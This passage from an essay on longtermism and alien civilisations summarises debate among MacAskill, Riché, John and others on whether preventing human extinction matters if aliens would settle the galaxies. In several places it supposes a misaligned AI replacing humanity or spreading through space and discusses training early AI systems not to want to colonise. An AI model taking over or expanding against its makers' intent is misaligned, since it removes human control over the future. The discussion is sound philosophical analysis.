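Tremlett (2025) hosted a written debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, in which Riché put both hypotheses to the participants. Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser, found it plausible that other civilisations, if they exist, would take most of the resources. He thought it implausible that they would use them as well as we would, because we can steer our own future towards what we think best but cannot steer theirs. Riché replied that the hypothesis compares what each civilisation can be expected to achieve, whoever steers it.

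John then asked whether releasing a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would be much like letting aliens take over. Riché said it would be worse, because an alien civilisation still has some chance of building an AI with good values, while a misaligned AI comes from an attempt that has already failed.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, was sympathetic to Riché's approach but raised a harder problem. Suppose our future is worth V as things stand, and we could raise its value to V+ or lower it to V−. MacAskill asked which of the three we should assume a typical alien civilisation's future is worth, and saw no reason to choose V. Riché answered that the choice hardly matters if V, V+ and V− differ by less than 1 per cent, but accepted that the gap could be larger if we were choosing the values of the first superintelligence.

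This answer weakens the practical case for existence neutrality. If even our best efforts would change the value of our future by less than 1 per cent, we would have little reason to put improving it ahead of surviving. If they could change it a lot, our civilisation might end up much better or worse than a typical one.

### Does competition favour the wrong values?

Jim Buhler argues that the civilisations with the most space will tend to be those that wanted it most. A group that values spreading for its own sake launches as soon as it can, while one that worries about spreading misery delays to work out how to avoid it, and may decide not to go.

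Selection can work between civilisations, because those keenest to expand get the most territory. It can also work within a civilisation, because the members who care most about expansion end up with most of its resources. Buhler expects competition within a civilisation to matter far more, unless the civilisation locks in its values before competition can change them. Advanced AI could speed up this competition. Buhler also discusses Hanson's suggestion that people today are unusually free to hold values that do not help them compete.

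One reply is that a civilisation with other aims can expand first and pursue them later. How much it loses by being careful depends on the kind of care. With a neighbour 200 million light years away, as in the earlier example, thinking for 10,000 years before launch would lose us only about one part in 15,000 of our share. Slower ships would matter more. If a rival's ships travel at close to light speed and ours are 1 per cent slower, ours arrive about 100 million years later over a distance of 10 billion light years. If ours are slower by only one part in a trillion, they arrive four days later, which gives the rival no time to build defences. Cosmic expansion ends the race long before so small a difference in speed would matter.

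A commenter on Buhler's argument points out that selection would be much harsher if a civilisation had to do something terrible to reach the limits of technology. If the only route involved creating minds that suffer, civilisations that refused to do so would fall behind those that did not care, but if there were many routes, the ones that refused could choose another. Another commenter expects selection to be weak, because the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more eager for power than average.

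If Buhler is right, an early power probably cares more about expansion than we do and less about suffering. But the same competition would change our descendants, who might also come to value expansion above all else. Strong selection could therefore make both futures bad while leaving r close to 1. It would make r low only if we, unlike others, locked in better values before the competition changed us.

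### Survival or a better future?

These disagreements affect how much effort should go into preventing extinction and how much into improving what our descendants do. If we died out, others would take some fraction c of the resources we would have used. If value is proportional to resources and our own future would be good, our survival adds

1 − cr

times the value of that future. If nobody else exists, c is 0 and our survival adds the full amount. If c is 84 per cent, as in the estimate that counts our exact copies, the result depends on r:

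| Others' use compared with ours (r) | Value our survival adds, as a fraction of our future's value |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.42 |

When r is negative, our survival adds more than the value of our own future, because it also keeps galaxies from a civilisation that would use them to do harm. The formula leaves out the deaths of the eight billion people alive today, which are a strong reason to prevent extinction whatever others would do with the galaxies.

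In an exchange that *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes, MacAskill says one could reasonably put a 90 per cent chance on another technological species evolving on Earth after us, and the same chance on aliens settling our region. If the two are independent, the chance that nobody would use the region is only 1 per cent. Ord replies that he thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect. If there is a 50 per cent chance that we are alone, and otherwise others would take everything and use it 90 per cent as well as we would, our survival still adds 55 per cent of the value of our future.

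Riché thinks that existence neutrality would make work against nuclear war and engineered pandemics less important than most longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, now assume. Riché would put more effort into ensuring that AI has good values if our civilisation does expand, and into keeping a misaligned AI from spreading through space, for example by training early AI systems not to want to colonise it. If other civilisations exist, a worthless AI civilisation may take galaxies that they would have used well.

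In Riché's simple model, there is an even chance that an AI we build has good values. If nobody would replace us, preventing nuclear and biological extinction is 56 per cent as valuable as improving the AI's values. If other civilisations would make up 75 per cent of the loss, that figure falls to 14 per cent, while keeping a misaligned AI at home goes from having no value to being 56 per cent as valuable as improving the AI's values.

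Several participants in Tremlett's debate gave other reasons for favouring survival or improvement. Andreas Mogensen, also a philosopher at Oxford, argued that extinction is permanent, while better values and institutions may not last. MacAskill replied that lock-in seems quite a bit more likely than extinction this century, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and star systems may be easy to defend. He also expected little spending on improving the distant future, whereas governments already have reasons to prevent their citizens' deaths.

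John's case for improvement rests on expecting our civilisation to achieve only about 0.0001 per cent of all possible value by default, and does not depend on aliens. On that estimate, adding one percentage point to the chance of making the best use of 1 per cent of the universe would be worth 100 times as much as preventing certain extinction. MacAskill objected that someone this pessimistic might have to accept a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction in return for a 0.1 per cent chance of controlling how the universe is used.

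People on opposite sides may still support some of the same work. MacAskill pointed out that an AI that replaced humanity could build its own civilisation, so intelligent life from Earth would survive. If survival is defined that way, most work to prevent an AI takeover counts as improving the future rather than ensuring survival. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists other possible actions, but warns that many may prove misguided or even harmful.

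### Views that put suffering first

Some people think that creating a happy person does not make the world better, but that creating a miserable one makes it worse. They would see no loss in a galaxy left empty, and neither would negative utilitarians, who aim only to reduce suffering. *The asymmetry and the far future* argues that, with some plausible further assumptions, the two views have much the same practical implications.

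The ratio r can then be misleading. Suppose our civilisation would produce 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering in a region, and another would produce 100 and 2. If one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness, the totals are 99 and 98, so r is 0.99. For someone who counts only suffering, the other civilisation is twice as bad, and an empty region is better than either.

Mogensen argues against the idea that adding happy people is neutral by comparing four outcomes. The numbers give each person's welfare, and a dash means that the person never exists:

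| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B and C have the same number of people at the same levels of welfare, so they seem equally good. C and D contain the same people and the same total welfare, so someone who adds up welfare should consider them equally good. That makes B and D equally good. But D is A with one more happy person, so if adding happy people is neutral, D is no better than A. Then B is no better than A either, even though B has two good lives in place of a miserable one.

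Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who holds that we do not benefit people by creating them, found the example compelling. He would rather give up the idea of a single ranking of outcomes than his view about creating people.

Aliens complicate moral views that count only individuals who will exist whatever we do. As MacAskill noted, almost anything we do changes which people are born later, but not which aliens exist far away. Leaving galaxies to those aliens would therefore benefit particular individuals who would exist anyway. On a strict version of such a view, distant aliens could have a stronger claim on our help than our remote descendants.

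### Views on which size matters little

MacAskill also doubts that value keeps growing in proportion to resources. He imagines a large, free and peaceful society that stays in the Solar System and lasts five billion years, until the Sun dies. There are about 10²² stars within reach, so if value is proportional to resources, this society achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. It would also be better to take a 10 per cent chance of a society 20 times as large, with a 90 per cent chance of extinction, than to have the smaller society for certain. MacAskill finds this hard to accept.

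He suggests that, if value has an upper limit, such a society might already be more than halfway to it. Losing every other star would then remove less than half of the possible value, even if others achieved nothing with them. John objected that a fixed limit on how many happy people are worth having seems arbitrary, and MacAskill agreed that every alternative has serious problems.

It also matters whether the limit applies to the whole universe or to each civilisation separately. If it applies to the whole universe, good societies elsewhere may already have brought the total close to the limit, and our survival would add little. If it applies to each civilisation, a good society around the Sun would add just as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one.
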